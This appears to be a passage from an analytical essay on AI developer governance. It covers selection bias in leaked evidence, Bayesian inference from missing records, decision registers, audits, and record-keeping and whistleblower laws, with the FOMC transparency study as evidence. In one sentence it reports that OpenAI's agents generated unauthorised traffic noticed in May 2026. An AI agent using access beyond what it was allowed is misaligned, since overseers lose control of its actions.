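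The missing detail matters because the summary says that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both statements could be true if the directors thought the products were safe enough but stopped believing what Altman told them about safety. A researcher who read only one of these accounts could conclude either that preferences about safety played no part or that they were decisive, depending on which one they read.

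### Why the surviving evidence misleads

People are more likely to talk to a journalist, sue or resign in public after they lose an argument or somebody gets hurt than after a meeting goes well, so the known cases overrepresent conflict.

Suppose that safety staff object to 100 decisions in a year, and managers give way in 90 cases and overrule them in 10. Journalists hear about 1 in 30 of the cases in which managers gave way and 6 in 10 of those in which they didn't:

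| | Actual cases | Chance of a report | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers gave way | 90 | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Managers overruled staff | 10 | 6 in 10 | 6 |

Managers overruled staff in two thirds of the reported cases but in only a tenth of all cases. If we knew how likely each kind of case was to be reported, we could correct the error by dividing each reported count by that probability, which would recover the original 90 cases where managers did not overrule staff and 10 where they did. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. Reading more case studies doesn't help either. Dür points out that even a combined analysis of many case studies would not support general conclusions, because researchers mostly choose decisions that caused a public fight.

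The people who wrote the surviving documents also had their reasons for writing them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos that OpenAI employees, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, compiled about Altman's alleged deceptions. Both later left and founded competing companies. The memos have an advantage over later interviews because the employees wrote them while still working with Altman. But a list of someone's deceptions leaves out the occasions when he was honest. Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, and no court or regulator has confirmed the most serious claims.

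A trial may still rely on people's memories, even though both sides can produce documents. After two weeks of testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive evidence had appeared. The judge said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed.

Leaks and lawsuits rarely reveal quiet agreement, because it leaves nobody with a grievance. Even less often do they show managers adjusting a decision to reactions they expect. The public evidence therefore probably exaggerates how often managers overrule their staff and understates the influence of groups that managers consider but don't hear from.

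### When is silence informative?

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that a staff objection was decisive in stopping a launch. We search for a record of this and find none.

At a company that keeps poor records, there might be a 0.8 probability of finding nothing even if the objection was decisive. If it was not decisive, the probability might be 0.9. (It isn't 1, because an employee who exaggerated her own part might leave a misleading memo.) Bayes' rule then gives

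(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47,

so the search has taught us almost nothing. If good records cut the first figure to 0.1, the same empty search gives

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.10.

Good records also narrow disagreements between people who start with different opinions:

| Probability before the search | Nothing found, poor records | Nothing found, good records |
|---|---|---|
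| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

After the search, the sceptic and the believer are still 0.6 apart if the records are poor, but less than 0.3 apart if the records are good. With good records, both think the objection was probably not decisive.

A gap in the record can count against the company if people delete embarrassing messages more often than harmless ones. Suppose we start with a 0.5 probability that executives ignored a warning. If the relevant messages would be missing with probability 0.9 when they had ignored it and 0.6 when they had not, finding them missing raises our estimate to 0.6. Donato's instruction to the jury rests on similar reasoning. But if a company deletes every chat after 24 hours, the two probabilities are equal and the estimate should not change.

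### What outcomes can still tell us

Even without a record of deliberation, researchers can use launch dates, published plans and the models themselves to tell whether a company changed course, by how much, and how close the result came to what each group had asked for. Where a rule applied in one place and not in another, as with Google's Bard in the EU, comparing the two places can also show that a regulator probably caused a delay.

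Outcomes can't show which group was responsible when several wanted the same thing, or whether managers were applying a fixed standard or reacting to the news. A researcher without internal evidence on these points should report a range.

Imagine 20 launches to which staff objected, asking for a delay or stronger safeguards. Documents show that the objection changed the decision in 4 cases and made no difference in 6. For the remaining 10 there is no evidence either way. The share of cases in which staff had influence then lies between

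4/20 = 20 per cent and (4 + 10)/20 = 70 per cent.

Outcomes can narrow this range. If 5 of the 10 unexplained launches went ahead on the planned date with the planned safeguards, the objections changed nothing in those cases, and the upper limit falls to 9/20, or 45 per cent. This assumes that staff had not influenced the plan itself. If managers had added a week to the schedule because they expected an objection, staff did influence it. If this happened in all five cases, the upper limit returns to 70 per cent.

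The researcher should publish both limits and the assumption that separates them. Averaging 20 and 45 would mean guessing that staff had influence in half of the unexplained cases. For a single decision, she can similarly give the probabilities that a sceptic and a believer would each reach from the same evidence, as in the table above.

### A register of decisions and objections

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers record each consequential decision before they act on it. Each entry would name the people who supplied the evidence, those who challenged the decision and the person who made it. It would mark each challenge as accepted, overridden or ignored, and state whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The outcome would be added later. The public would see only a summary, while an independent supervisor, which does not yet exist, would keep the evidence and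 the challengers' names.

The register would have to cover much more than launches. By the time managers choose a launch date, others have decided which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from its agents, but the company understood the significance of that traffic only after an audit in July. An entry from May could have shown who saw the traffic, who decided it could wait, and whether anyone disagreed.

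Counting the decisions that changed after a challenge would reveal agreements that never reach the press. But the timing could be a coincidence, so each entry should include the plan as it stood before the challenge.

The influence of investors, users and governments would be harder to find in the register, since they don't file challenges. A manager who brings a launch forward because of worries about the share price has little reason to write that down. One improvement would be to ask the decision-maker to state in advance what would change her mind, such as a worse test result, a rival's launch or an objection from a regulator. She could lie, but she would have to do it before knowing how the decision would turn out, and others could compare her answer with what she did next time.

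Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to try half-measures, such as having staff log objections after a decision, when it is too late to affect it. They also warn that a manager with too much personal exposure may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge how a decision was made instead of how it turned out.

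A developer could start a register without a new law or its competitors' consent. It is unknown whether one would work at an AI company, because the paper supports the idea with analogies from other fields, and its authors acknowledge that these do not prove the arrangements would transfer. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

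Outside auditors could look for evidence the company does not want to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend letting auditors see governance records, interview staff and examine safety decisions. An auditor who chose interviewees at random would also hear from contented staff, and so get a less biased sample than leaks provide.

The proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they provide. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. The second relies less on a company's own statements and is the near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception at the fourth level, but neither it nor the third is feasible yet. A company could therefore probably still hide an investor's role in a launch.

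These audits are meant to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true. An auditor could confirm that all the tests took place without asking why managers picked the launch date, so that question would have to be added to the auditor's task. At present, developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

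In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Neither company appears to have published a list of the records evaluators may read, even after OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood Research.

Evaluators with full employee access might still not see the most important records. An ordinary engineer can usually see test results and technical discussions, but not board minutes or the chief executive's messages to investors. Evaluators could therefore learn a lot about staff objections but very little about shareholder pressure, and might overestimate the staff's influence. Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators after the dismissals at OpenAI.

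Rosenbacke and colleagues make the more basic objection that the promised evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They compare these evaluators unfavourably with bank supervisors, whom the bank doesn't pay and who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Access matters more than the power to stop a launch when finding out whose preferences counted. But managers would have more reason to write down their arguments if a supervisor could halt a launch until they did.

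### Legal duties to keep records, and to protect people who talk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a record of decisions. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The Office can request these records, but the public generally can't see them. A company could comply with a polished justification written by its lawyers, and the code does not explicitly require it to list the commercial reasons for a launch date.

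California's SB 53 requires large developers to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the frameworks and model reports they publish. An investigator could later check what a company had removed from the published versions, but would not necessarily learn who had argued against a release. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks from retaliation if they report a grave danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and brief their directors every quarter. These briefings could be valuable evidence of what the board knew and when. OpenAI had already created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review.

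Stronger whistleblower protection should reveal more ignored warnings, and it would help outsiders check the companies' own accounts. It won't make the known cases more representative, because the law protects people who report dangers and violations. It doesn't protect an employee who reveals that managers delayed a harmless feature to please a cloud supplier. Researchers should therefore treat whistleblowers' reports as evidence about particular decisions and not use them to estimate how often managers listen to warnings.

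### Does recording change what people say?

People may speak less freely if they know someone will read their words. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts of all those meetings still existed. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same for future meetings.

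Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested this by comparing what members said before and after the discovery, mainly between 1989 and 1997. The transcripts are unusually good evidence because, in the earlier years, people spoke believing that no one outside would ever read them.

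A simple comparison could mislead, since the economy and the topics of discussion also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who had little experience in the Federal Reserve system with those who had a lot. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them most. The model was

y = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + η × experience + φ × (experience × after 1993),

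where y is some feature of a member's speech, such as how many numbers he mentions, and experience is in years. The first two terms remove lasting differences between members and anything that affected everyone at a given meeting. η is the ordinary effect of another year's experience, and φ measures how much that effect changed once members expected publication.

Newcomers seem to have prepared better. In the first part of each meeting, when members described the state of the economy, φ for numbers was −0.21. A newcomer's count of numbers therefore rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, which is about half the earlier average of 8.3. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics.

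Newcomers became more cautious in the second part, when members discussed what to do about interest rates after hearing Greenspan's proposal. Relative to experienced colleagues, they made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. Their topics also became more like those of members who agreed with Greenspan. This last result is weaker evidence of conformity than it sounds, because Hansen and colleagues inferred agreement from topics. When they used a hand-coded record of open disagreement instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

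To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics one member raised turned up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers' topics turned up more often after 1993, including in what Greenspan said at the next meeting. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is plausible, but the measure shows only that people talked about the same subjects. Greenspan could have taken up a newcomer's topic to reject her argument.

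AI developers might see more harm and less benefit. The Federal Reserve's committee takes its formal meetings seriously and tries to follow the spirit of a federal law on open government, whereas executives at a private company can settle a launch over the phone. Even so, Greenspan used to visit other governors in their offices before meetings to tell them which way he was leaning. These visits probably don't explain the results, which got stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors based in Washington. An engineer who objects to a launch may also have more to fear, since the manager she contradicts could dismiss her.

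Delayed publication only partly solves the problem, because members of the committee became more cautious even though nobody would read their words for five years. After five years, most of the AI models concerned will be out of use, but a former employee may still be working in the industry and a company may still face lawsuits. A shorter delay would be more useful to researchers but would probably make staff more guarded.

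Confidential records might do less harm than public ones. The Federal Reserve study can't confirm this, because it compares meetings that members thought were private with meetings whose transcripts they expected the public to read. It includes no meetings whose records members expected a supervisor to read and keep secret. Hiding the names of those who object, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, would reduce the fear that seems to have affected newcomers most, though colleagues in a small team could often guess who had objected. The larger difficulty is that a court may order a company to hand over a confidential record, so its lawyers will advise managers to write as little as possible. Legislators could reduce that problem by limiting how plaintiffs may use such records.

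A developer could also record less. To judge whether an objection changed a launch, researchers mainly need the plan before the objection, the test results, the date and substance of the objection, and the name of the person who decided. None of this requires a transcript, so staff could still argue freely in the meeting.
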